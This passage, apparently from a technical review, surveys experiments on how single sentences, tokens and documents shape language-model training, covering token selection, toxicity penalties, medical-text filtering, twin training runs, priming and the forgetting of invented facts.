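The claim therefore holds most readily for narrow facts and rules that few tokens bear on, such as a person's birthday or the meaning of a symbol that one author invented. It fails for abilities that many tokens each support weakly, such as writing grammatical English. A researcher can't reliably tell the two cases apart by looking at individual tokens. At the break-even point, the standard deviation of the tokens' effects is 20 times their average, so it would take about 1,600 tokens for the average to be two standard errors from zero.

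The independence assumption matters too. Tokens in the same sentence share a subject, so their alignments are probably similar. In the extreme case, all the tokens in a sentence have the same alignment. If the chapter has 400 sentences of 20 tokens each, each sentence's total then has a standard deviation of 1, and the chapter's total has a standard deviation of 20. About one time in three, a chapter with no steady alignment would help or harm the capability at least as much as the invented sentence helps it.

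The comparison also assumes that both texts are in the same batch, so the training program divides both gradients by the same number of tokens. The result is different when fine-tuning uses one text per update and averages the loss over that text. The sentence's average alignment is 1.0 and the weakly helpful chapter's is 0.01, so one update on the sentence has 100 times the effect of one update on the chapter.

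The sentence's effect can be larger than a chapter's and still be hard to see. In a batch of 2,097,152 independent tokens with no steady alignment, the total effect has a standard deviation of about 72, more than three times the sentence's effect of 20.

### Choosing examples by reducible loss

The first three conditions resemble an older rule for choosing training data. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to find the examples that would most reduce a model's loss on a held-out set, which is data kept apart from training. Training on every candidate to find out would cost too much. They used Bayes' rule to show that, for a model that updates its beliefs perfectly, the drop in held-out loss from learning an example equals

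(loss on the example now) − (loss on the example after also learning the held-out set)

The equation holds because the example helps to predict the held-out set exactly as much as the held-out set helps to predict the example. Mindermann and colleagues approximate this difference with what they call the reducible holdout loss. Suppose a model gives an example's correct answer a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.30 nats. If learning the held-out set would raise the probability to 0.5, the reducible loss is 1.61. If the label is wrong, the held-out set doesn't help to predict it and the reducible loss is about zero. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to reduce.

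In practice, they estimated the second term with a separate, often smaller model trained only on the held-out set. At each step they drew a batch ten times as large as they needed and trained the main model on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss. These shortcuts changed the selection considerably. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking of examples correlated at 0.51 with the ranking from the closest version of the rule that was practical to compute.

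The rule still needed far fewer passes through the data than random selection. On more than a million clothing pictures from the web, it took 2 passes to match the best accuracy that random selection achieved in 50. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, it reached 75 percent accuracy in 3 passes, while random selection took 34.

High loss alone was a poor guide to which examples to train on. Mindermann and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the images with the highest loss reached 28 percent accuracy, because this method kept selecting mislabelled images. Accuracy was 85 percent with random selection and 91 percent with selection by reducible loss.

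These experiments selected whole labelled examples, mostly images, for classification, and did not train a language model to predict text. The rule also measures value for the held-out set as a whole, so it would reject many of the sentences that the claim is about. If the held-out set never mentions Anya, a model trained on it and the model in training both give October a probability of about 1/12, so the reducible loss at that token is zero. The rule would skip the only sentence from which the model could learn her birthday. "Learnable" here means predictable from other data, but a model can learn an isolated fact only by memorizing it.

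### Selecting single tokens

Two years later, *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used a similar subtraction to choose individual tokens. The researchers first tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while further training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably for only 26 percent of the held-out tokens. It stayed low for 51 percent, stayed high for 11 percent and rose for 12 percent.

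They then trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of curated mathematical text, some of it generated by GPT models. For every token in a batch, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. Only the 60 percent of tokens with the largest differences counted towards the gradient, though the model still received the others as context. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests was 38.1 percent, compared with 21.6 percent after ordinary training on the same pages. For Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, 70 percent of the tokens counted towards the gradient, and average accuracy was 66.2 percent instead of 55.8 percent.

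TinyLlama's accuracy rose from 6.4 to 29.8 percent on school word problems, but only from 23.0 to 24.7 percent on exam questions in science and mathematics. Much of the benefit depended on the curated text, which ordinary training did not use. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages as TinyLlama, and kept the tokens it predicted most easily and with the least uncertainty, the average on six of the tests rose from 21.5 to 24.8 percent. With the reference model trained on curated text, that average was 44.1 percent.

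*Rho-1* is therefore good evidence that a developer can ignore many tokens when teaching a model a particular kind of task. It's weaker evidence that a few sentences account for most of the learning, since well over half of the tokens were kept. The result also depends on what the model has already learned. TinyLlama predicted about half of the tokens well before this training began, whereas such tokens mattered a lot to the GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained from scratch.

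### Deleting documents and penalising tokens

The contrast between documents and their parts is sharper for toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text. They used influence functions to estimate how much each document raised the model's probability of producing a set of toxic continuations. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

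Deleting documents did little to reduce toxicity. Removing up to 10 percent of them reduced it by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model clearly worse at ordinary text, raising its perplexity by 21 percent. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the average loss rose by about 0.19 nats per token.

Coalson and colleagues then changed three things. They subtracted the score for non-toxic continuations, because common words such as "the" had scored highly for toxic ones. They also scored each token separately and selected those above the 99th percentile, along with the token on either side, from the documents where high-scoring tokens were most concentrated. The selected tokens made up 2 percent of the text. During training, the researchers reversed the sign of the loss on these tokens, so the model learned to make them less likely.

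To measure the result, they generated 25 continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts and scored them with Detoxify, a program that classifies text as toxic or not. They also trained models on text in which they had replaced whole documents, either those with words from a banned list or those Detoxify marked as toxic.

| Training of Pythia-160M | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Loss on ordinary text (nats) |
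|---|---|---|
| All text | 56% | 3.25 |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 39% | 3.24 |
| Documents marked by Detoxify replaced | 30% | 3.24 |
| 2 percent of tokens penalised | 5% | 3.29 |

The method also worked on a model with a billion weights, where the share of prompts fell from 59 to 6.5 percent. The loss on ordinary text rose more there, by 0.17 nats.

Matlin and colleagues attribute the failed deletion to scoring units of text that were too large. That is probably part of the explanation, but the first influence scores were evidently also a poor way to choose documents. In the table, replacing documents marked by Detoxify nearly halved the share of prompts with toxic continuations, so acting on whole documents can work if the right ones are chosen. This comparison favours Detoxify somewhat, because the same program selected the documents and judged the results.

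The penalty also accounts for some of the difference. In tests on a model with 410 million weights, Coalson and colleagues report that ignoring the selected tokens worked less well than penalising them, but still better than replacing the documents marked by Detoxify. Choosing tokens therefore seems to help on its own, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of unit size, because the scores used for selection also differed.

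Penalising a token also has a different effect from leaving it out of training. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the activations of the billion-weight model that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts. When they pushed the activations the other way along it, the penalised model produced at least one toxic continuation for every prompt. They conclude that the model had learned, at least in part, to suppress toxicity. A model that had never trained on the tokens would have had nothing to suppress, so the drop from 56 to 5 percent doesn't measure how much toxicity a model learns from them.

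The result depended on how much text around each high-scoring token was selected. When only the high-scoring tokens were selected, the model with 410 million weights produced toxic continuations for 43 percent of prompts. Adding one neighbouring token on each side reduced this to 9 percent, but adding two on each side raised it to 45 percent. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider selection included too much harmless text. The total number of selected tokens was capped, so the extra neighbours may also have taken the place of toxic tokens.

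### Filtering medical text out of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come closest to comparing small stretches of text with whole documents. They wanted to keep a model from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without weakening its knowledge of biology. They worked with tokens partly because GPT-2 had picked up some basic French, although its training text was in English with only occasional French phrases, such as a quotation inside an English article.

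Trained classifiers marked medical content in a collection of educational web pages. One kind of filter removed whole documents. The other ignored the loss on the marked tokens, and either left them in the input or replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never received them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights, varying the strictness of both filters to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both filters led to the same loss on medical articles, the models trained with the token filter had the lower loss on biology articles. Removing short stretches thus weakened the unwanted ability just as much, with less harm to the model's other abilities.

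For the largest models, an ordinary run would need about one thirtieth of the computation used with document filtering to reach the same loss on medical text. It would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used with token filtering, which replaces individual tokens. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. In written answers to health questions, those trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

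The gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests that the model learned a good deal from medical passages inside mostly non-medical documents, since a document filter tends to leave these passages in. But the gap does not isolate their effect. Rathi and Radford set each classifier at the threshold that best balanced missed medical text against wrongly removed text, so the two filters may have removed different amounts. The token filter also removed medical words from the context used for other predictions.

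### What a direct comparison would need

None of these four experiments compares a sentence with a chapter. Mindermann and colleagues selected labelled examples, and Lin and colleagues kept most of the text. The other two groups changed how models trained on large numbers of tokens spread over many documents. In *IF-GUIDE*, 2 percent of the text was 20 million tokens, equal to a million sentences of 20 tokens each. The results support the claim's premise that parts of a document can differ greatly in their effect, but they don't show how often a single sentence has more effect than a chapter.

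A direct test would start several runs from one checkpoint, giving one the sentence and another the chapter. Each would need a control run that received neutral text of the same length, because the chapter displaces 8,000 tokens of other text and the sentence only 20. The experimenter would compare the runs' losses on questions about the chosen ability and repeat the experiment with several seeds. The choice of sentence, chapter and ability could decide the outcome in advance. Asking for a person's birthday favours a sentence that states it over a chapter on whaling, while testing general reading ability favours the chapter. To find out how common each outcome is, the experimenter would have to sample sentences, chapters and abilities without regard to the expected result.

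### A sentence's place in its document

The same sentence can have different effects at the beginning and end of a document, because its gradient depends on the text before it in the context window. Suppose a biography opens with Anya's birthday. The model must predict the date from little more than her name, and a later question will also provide nearly nothing else. If the date comes after three paragraphs about her childhood, the activations used to predict it also reflect those paragraphs, so the update partly associates the date with them.

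A toy example illustrates the size of the effect. Let the first number in an activation stand for Anya's name and the second for the surrounding text. The activation is (1, 0) for both the question and the opening sentence, and (0.6, 0.8) for the late sentence. The dot product with the question's activation is 1 for the opening sentence and 0.6 for the late one, so with equal errors, an update on the late sentence changes the answer 60 percent as much as an update on the opening sentence. If the earlier paragraphs also contain hints that she was born in autumn, and these raise the probability of October from 1/12 to 1/2, the error on the late sentence shrinks and the figure falls to about 33 percent.

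By this reasoning, a model should recall facts from the start of a document more easily than later ones when it is questioned without the document. This may not hold for facts at the start of a window, because the cut may have separated the sentence from the name it refers to.

Ordinary documents are a poor test of whether a fact's position affects how well a model learns it, because writers tend to put the main facts first, and other documents repeat those facts more often than the details further down. A fair test would place invented facts at different points in otherwise identical documents, train a model on them, and then ask about each fact without showing the document. If position matters, a sentence standing alone may have more effect on recall than the same sentence deep inside a chapter.

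### How a text's value changes during training

A sentence can outweigh a chapter at one checkpoint but not at the next. In the invented calculation, suppose the model learns the sentence until each token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.99. If nothing else changes, each token's error shrinks to about one ninetieth of its earlier size, and the sentence's total effect falls from 20 to about 0.2, less than a typical chapter has by chance. A whole collection of good text can lose its advantage in a similar way. Matlin and colleagues cite training runs on limited pools of web pages in which unfiltered text overtook a filtered selection once the model had gone through the selection too many times.

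Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed such changes over entire training runs. They measured, without reference to any particular task, how much an update on a piece of text reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the weights at the end of the run. If a single weight is 0 now and ends at 1, an update of +0.1 cuts the squared distance from 1 to 0.81, a contribution of 0.19. An update of −0.1 raises it to 1.21, a contribution of −0.21.

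They applied this to 18 runs from the Pythia family, with models of 70 million to 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints per run. They measured the contribution of each window of 2,048 tokens. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked after about 40,000 of the 143,000 updates. For most of the first 70,000 updates, at most about 1 percent of windows moved the weights away from their final values, but by the end 8 to 10 percent did.

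The most useful kind of text also changed during training. Nishida and colleagues sorted windows into 26 subjects and looked at the lowest and highest 5 percent by contribution at each stage. In the first half of training, text about science and computing made up a large share of the lowest group. Later, its share of that group shrank and its share of the highest group tended to grow, while books and literature became more common in the lowest group. Text that is hard to predict contributed most in the middle of training. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and seeds, though several shifts came later in smaller models.

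The results from early in training are the least reliable. To score a window, Nishida and colleagues used the nearest earlier checkpoint instead of the exact weights. When they tested this approximation on the smallest model, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact ranking late in training but only 0.59 early on, when literature appeared to matter most. Their formula for single windows also assumes plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with Adam or a similar optimizer.

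Moving towards the final weights is also different from gaining an ability. Nishida and colleagues also scored windows by how well their gradients aligned with the gradient of the loss on held-out text about a chosen subject. With this score, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. When the held-out text was about science, science windows were most overrepresented among the top scores early in training, when they did poorly on distance to the final weights.

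## What a single exposure leaves behind

A twin run repeats another training run exactly, with the same starting weights, random choices and order of text, except that it leaves out one passage. Researchers rarely compare two runs this way because each passage needs a training run of its own. Two experiments from 2026 made the comparison practical, one by using very small models and the other by testing thousands of documents in a single run.

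### One passage in a small model

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. For each of eight seeds, they trained a twin and three models that differed from it in one row of one batch. Each batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. They made the change at update 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate first reached its peak.

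For each seed, three of the four models received a replacement row that was the same except for a 194-token passage. One passage was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles. Another was about Jimmie Nicol, the real drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training text. The third consisted of random keyboard characters. Just before the change, all four models of a seed had bit-identical weights. Replacing the row altered the batch's gradient by about 2 percent of its length.

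Fifty updates later, the models that had trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than the models that had trained on the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token. The models that had trained on the Nicol passage predicted that passage better, by 0.044 nats per token. Both results held for all eight seeds. A difference of 0.04 nats makes a typical token only 4 percent more probable, but over 194 tokens it adds up to about 8 nats, which makes the whole passage about 2,000 to 5,000 times more probable.

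Speck and Shepard compared models that had received different passages with each other, because two such models differ only in the 194 tokens, while a model and its twin differ in the entire row. Comparing the models with their twins would have been misleading, since the largest difference at the end of training, 0.052 nats, was on a passage that those models had never received.

By the end of training, the advantage was 0.0095 nats on the Harrington passage and slightly negative on the Nicol passage, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Speck and Shepard define the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect as the true difference it would find 80 percent of the time. This limit was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage, so the experiment would very probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. The limit was 0.079 nats for the Nicol passage,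 well above the original effect of 0.044, so the experiment can't establish that this effect faded. An effect of 0.01 or 0.02 nats could have persisted unnoticed on either passage. The passage measurements were exploratory, as Speck and Shepard added them after seeing their main results.

### Distant weights, similar predictions

While the effect on the passage faded, the weights moved further apart. The straight-line distance between the Harrington models and their twins was 1.4 after fifty updates, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end. Averaged over all three passages, the final distance was 44 percent of the distance between twins with different seeds, which had started from unrelated weights.

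After the replaced row, a model and its twin trained on identical text, but they computed slightly different gradients from it, and the differences built up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that the same thing happens in small image classifiers without any change in the data. They copied a network, altered the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order. At the very start of training, altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up clearly different. The same alterations had much less effect when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. Speck and Shepard replaced their row about 2 percent of the way through.

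Both teams used the loss barrier to judge whether two networks differ in a way that matters. They blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted in the same proportions. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks lie in the same basin, a region of possible weights in which the loss stays low along the line between the two networks.

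Blending GPT-2 models with different seeds raised their loss from about 3.2 nats to about 8.1, a barrier of 4.93. Between a model and its twin, the barrier was only 0.15 nats, 3 percent as high. So replacing the row moved the model a long way but kept it within the same basin. The 44 and 3 percent figures are not strictly comparable, partly because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its predictions. Models with different seeds order their units differently, which inflates the distance between them.

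The distance also barely depended on the passage's content. Random characters moved the weights as far as prose did, to within 2 percent. Weight distance is therefore a poor measure of a passage's contribution. Scoring text by whether it moves the weights towards their final values, as Nishida and colleagues did, also calls for caution, because a trivial change to the data would have given the same run different final values.

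Models that behave similarly on average can still disagree on particular questions. Speck and Shepard computed the barrier on text that mentions neither Harrington nor Nicol, so two models could match on that text and still give different answers about either man.

### Thousands of documents and a coin flip

When Banaei and colleagues reran OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, they replaced 0.2 percent of the windows with their own documents. They used the Allen Institute's released model as the twin, so they had to train only one new model. They inserted 7,814 documents in that run to get many measurements from it.

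This saves computation but creates a problem, because the loss on an inserted document may also fall as a result of training on the others. Banaei and colleagues dealt with it by collecting documents in pairs. The partners came from the same source and had similar lengths, and the model had found them about equally hard to predict before mid-training. A coin flip decided which partner to insert and which to hold out. A document's gain is

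τ(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

where L is the average log-probability per token under the new model or the twin. The effect of training on a document is then its own gain minus its partner's. If an inserted paper gains 0.06 nats and its partner gains 0.04, the effect is 0.02. Individual partners still differ in other ways, but because a coin chose between them, those differences cancel on average over many pairs.

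The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents, which were research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The new model trained once on one document from each pair. Banaei and colleagues had removed documents that shared 40 or more consecutive words with the earlier training text. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs.

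The inserted documents were much longer than a sentence. The full papers averaged about 8,700 tokens and the StackExchange posts about 800.

### Gains on papers the model never trained on

Predictions also improved on held-out documents, which neither model had trained on, by 0.0421 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. For arXiv, this spillover was larger than the 0.0232 nats gained from training on the paper itself. Predictions on an inserted arXiv paper therefore improved by roughly 0.065 nats per token in total, and nearly two thirds of that would have happened even if that paper had been left out.

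We would expect this from the dot-product rule, since research papers share notation, phrasing and structure, and about 90 percent of the inserted tokens came from arXiv. But the rerun also used different hardware and software settings from the original, and Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that these caused part of the gain. They think the data is the more likely cause, because the source with the most inserted text had the largest gain. The smaller gains did not correspond to the amount of inserted text in the same way.

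The held-out partners are necessary because of this spillover, whatever its cause. If Banaei and colleagues had only compared each inserted document with the twin, their estimate of the average effect would have been about twice as large.

### One document or a collection

The effect is clear on average, but it varied too much between pairs to make it easy to tell whether a model trained on a given document. The standard deviation was 0.031 nats, around a mean of 0.022. Banaei and colleagues set a threshold that only 1 percent of the held-out documents exceeded, and only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents exceeded it. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training text, fewer than one in 100 of those above the threshold would be documents the model had trained on.

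Adjusting each score for the noise in its own tokens raised the share of inserted documents identified to 8.8 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each source identified 52 percent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers, although the average effect per token was nearly the same. The posts are short and formulaic, and their gains varied less.

A collection is much easier to identify than a single document, because the variation averages out. With 13 pairs, the standard error of the mean effect is 0.031 / √13, or about 0.0086 nats, and the expected mean is about 2.6 times that. A test at the 5 percent level would detect the training about 80 percent of the time. A real investigator would not have the exact twin, but could instead use the official run with a different seed, which would require 14 pairs, or the published checkpoint from before mid-training, which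 would require 87.

The test also needs comparison texts that resemble the ones being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, in more than 99.9 percent of trials the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers. A larger collection would not fix this, because the spillover shifts all the papers in the same direction. The results suggest that a publisher in a copyright dispute could make a sound statistical case about a body of work if it had comparable unpublished texts, but rarely about one article.

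### How quickly the effect fades

In the finished model, documents inserted early had about the same effect as documents inserted late. But the checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates show that the model did forget some of what it had learned from them over tens of billions of tokens.

| When the document was inserted | Highest measured effect (nats) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end (nats) |
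|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

Because the learning rate fell throughout this stage, early documents changed the model more than late ones, but more of that change was lost in the longer training that followed. These two differences happened to cancel under this schedule and might not under another. The documents' effects also faded more than the table suggests, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 500 updates later on average, when some of the effect had already gone.

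The fading helps make sense of the smaller experiment. If the Harrington effect of 0.039 nats had also fallen to 21 percent, 0.008 nats would have remained. That is close to the 0.0095 nats that Speck and Shepard measured, and far below the 0.025 they could reliably detect. Their failure to find an effect at the end is therefore compatible with a small lasting trace. The two settings differ too much for the close agreement to mean much, because GPT-2 had barely begun to learn when it received the passage, while OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

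### More exposures, and further training

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times, in different batches.

| Times inserted | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect per insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of insertions. This differs from the worked example with three tokens, where the second update lowered the loss less than the first. In OLMo 2, each exposure changed the predictions so little that the error was almost the same at the next exposure. Even after 32 insertions, the probability of a typical token had only about doubled. The effect can't stay proportional indefinitely, because the loss can't fall below zero. The result concerns the loss on the papers themselves, not how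 facts accumulate over many exposures.

Repetition made it practical to identify single papers. The share identified at a 1 percent error rate rose from 6 percent after one insertion to 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. These shares are rough because each of the higher insertion counts had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers determined the threshold.

Banaei and colleagues tested whether the effect would last in a chatbot by putting the new model and its twin through the Allen Institute's post-training, which turns a model into an assistant. After fine-tuning on example conversations, 70 percent of the average effect remained. The figure rose to 90 percent after training on preferred answers, and was 89 percent after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

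Post-training kept most of the average effect but partly changed which documents showed it. Across pairs, the correlation between the effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. A randomly chosen inserted document had a larger gain than a randomly chosen held-out one 77 percent of the time before post-training and 70 percent afterwards.

### How a surprising text affects unrelated answers

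The spillover to other arXiv papers improved predictions, but training on a text can also lead a model to give wrong answers about other things. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, most written by Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The texts range from plain facts to nonsense, and each contains one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan" or "haggis". One text about hurricanes ends by stating that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, answered that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also mentioned vermilion in answers about sand and human skin.

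Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before training, then averaging the ratio over test sentences on the same theme. For example, if the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. Sentences on other themes, such as jobs or countries, showed much less priming.

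Each text had far more weight in this training than a sentence has in an ordinary run, because it filled one of the eight places in the batch for 20 to 40 updates in a row. In a further test with 20 updates between presentations, the same pattern appeared after three presentations.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the text before training on it. This predicted priming better than the text's length, its readability or the model's loss on the whole text. Priming was strong when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. The relationship held for PaLM 2 and two families of open models, Gemma and Llama.

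The dot-product rule explains part of this. A sentence that ends in "the color vermilion" resembles other sentences about colours, and a surprising word produces a large error. But the rule doesn't explain the threshold, because the error on the correct token rises only from 0.99 to 0.99999 as its probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. Another possibility is that priming is a by-product of the changes a model makes to memorize the keyword, which have to be larger when the keyword is surprising. Sun and colleagues found that memorization and priming rose together over the first five updates in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and they regard the mechanism as unknown.

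A rewriting experiment gives better evidence that the surprise itself matters. Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and had Gemini rewrite them so that other words led up to the keyword. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and its new version first mentioned a bright red-orange, which made "vermilion" easier to predict. The rewriting cut priming by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2, which still learned the original statements, and by about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama. Rewording the texts without such a lead-up reduced priming less, so varied wording doesn't fully explain the effect.

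As a second remedy, Sun and colleagues trained a model on a text and then undid the largest 8 percent of the weight changes. Priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96 percent, while its memory of the text stayed largely intact. Priming fell less in Gemma and Llama, by about 70 and 50 percent. It seems a model can retain a text without most of the changes that spread it into other answers, though nobody has yet explained why the largest changes would be the ones that spread it.

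### From better prediction to capability

None of these experiments tested whether a passage gave a model a new ability. Speck and Shepard measured the loss on the inserted text, as did Banaei and colleagues, while Sun and colleagues tracked a keyword that appeared where it did not belong. The effect can shrink considerably if the text used for measurement differs even slightly from the inserted text. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX source, the format they were written in, and then measured the loss on text taken from the PDF versions. The effect was only about 35 percent as large, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 53 percent.

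A twin run could in principle also measure a capability, if both models took a test. The difficulty is that one document's effect would be very small. The arXiv spillover allows a rough estimate. If the inserted arXiv text caused the whole gain of 0.0421 nats on other papers, and every token contributed equally, then a paper of 8,700 tokens, about one part in 7,000 of that text, contributed about 0.000006 nats per token. This is nearly 4,000 times smaller than the paper's effect on the model's loss on that same paper. It's also more than 1,000 times smaller than the typical difference in loss on a single document between two official runs with different seeds. Thousands of papers together can therefore make a model measurably better at predicting research papers, even if no twin run could detect what any one of them added.

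A narrow ability that depends on one passage, such as answering what instrument Gizmo Harrington played, would be easier to find. But fifty updates after the insertion, when the passage's effect was clear, Speck and Shepard's models could probably answer very few questions of any kind, because they had trained on only about 65 million tokens. A fairer test would insert the passage late in training, into a larger model that already answers questions well. Models with hundreds of billions of weights may retain more from one exposure than the models in these twin runs, which had at most a billion.

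## What repeated passes add

Useful facts usually appear more than once during a model's training. They recur in copies of the same page, in paraphrases, and in repeated passes over the whole dataset. Because the effect of one exposure fades, whether a model retains a fact at the end of training depends on how often the fact recurs, how soon, and in what form.

### Invented facts in OLMo's training

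Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process update by update. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a politician called Zorgon. They then resumed training OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, from saved checkpoints and replaced the original text in some of the windows with these passages.

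Forty of the passages appeared in training once. Another forty appeared ten times, word for word, once every 100 updates. The last forty also appeared ten times, but GPT-4 had paraphrased them so that the wording changed each time. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 updates.

Chang and colleagues tested the model on 15 sentences for each passage, measuring the log-probability it gave to the last few words of each sentence. Five came from the passage, such as one about political reform on Mars that ends in "Zorgon's leadership". Five reworded those sentences, and five required the model to combine statements from different parts of the passage.

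The probability of the right ending rose after every exposure and then fell. Each rise took several updates because the optimizer uses running averages. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for reworded sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. The first exposure raised the probability most, and later exposures each raised it by a smaller, roughly equal amount.

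A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure to a new fact than one with a billion. More training beforehand did not increase the gain, which was about the same for the 7-billion-weight model after 170 billion tokens as after 1.5 trillion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger collections of text help mainly because more facts then appear often enough for the model to retain them.

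The share of the gain that remained fell by a constant amount each time the number of updates since the last exposure grew tenfold:

R(t) ≈ a log₁₀(τ/t)

Here t is the number of updates since the gain peaked, a is the rate of forgetting, and τ is the point at which none of the gain remains. For copied sentences from the duplicated passages, at the checkpoint after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 and τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. By this formula, 60 percent of the gain remains after 100 updates, 35 percent after 1,000 and 10 percent after 10,000. The 10 percent figure and τ are extrapolations, because the experiment ended 1,500 updates after the insertions.

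### When gains add up

The formula allows a small calculation. Suppose that each exposure adds 0.2 nats to the log-probability of an answer, and that each gain fades separately, with a = 0.25 and τ = 25,000. If exposures come every 5,000 updates, then just before the next one, the previous four still count, and together they are worth

0.25 × (log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 2.5 + log₁₀ 1.67 + log₁₀ 1.25) ≈ 0.35

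of a single gain, or 0.07 nats. The table gives the level at which the total settles for different intervals, and what this does to an answer that started with a probability of 0.1 percent.

| Updates between exposures | Earlier exposures that still count | Gain just before the next exposure (nats) | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 249 | 5.35 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.49 | 0.16% |
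| 5,000 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

Once these levels have settled, further training doesn't raise them. Chang and colleagues call the longest useful interval the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models answer questions about obscure facts so poorly.

A sharp threshold exists only if each gain falls all the way to zero. If every exposure permanently left even 2 percent of its gain, fifty exposures would add up to one full gain, however far apart they were. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, where the effect on a paper's own loss grew in proportion to the number of exposures, gives some reason to expect such a remainder. Documents seen early in that run kept about a fifth of their highest measured effect some 20,000 updates later, when the formula above would leave about 2 percent. The comparison is rough because the run's falling learning rate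 also slowed forgetting.

Chang and colleagues also cut the batch from 2,048 windows to 128. Each passage then made up a larger share of its batch, so training on it raised the probabilities more, but the gains faded sooner. The estimated point of complete forgetting for the duplicated passages fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. They conclude that large batches help a model retain what it has learned, but much of the difference comes from counting in tokens. The smaller batch produces 16 times as many updates from the same amount of text, and counted in updates, the estimate fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. The small-batch runs also started with a fresh optimizer state, which made the first updates unstable.

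### Duplicates against paraphrases

Exact duplicates raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did, even the probabilities of reworded sentences and of sentences that combined statements. But the gains from duplicates tended to fade faster, and the two groups of passages were at a similar level 1,000 updates after the last insertion. Chang and colleagues see this as one reason models improve when developers remove duplicate pages.

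The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The rate of forgetting for reworded sentences was 0.24 with duplicates and 0.20 with paraphrases at the earliest checkpoint, but 0.21 for both at the latest. For sentences that combined statements, gains from paraphrases faded faster at the latest checkpoint. The two groups also contained different passages, and the paraphrases were incomplete. One shortened version of the Mars passage leaves out "Mars' inhabitants", one of the tested endings.

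### From memorized to usable

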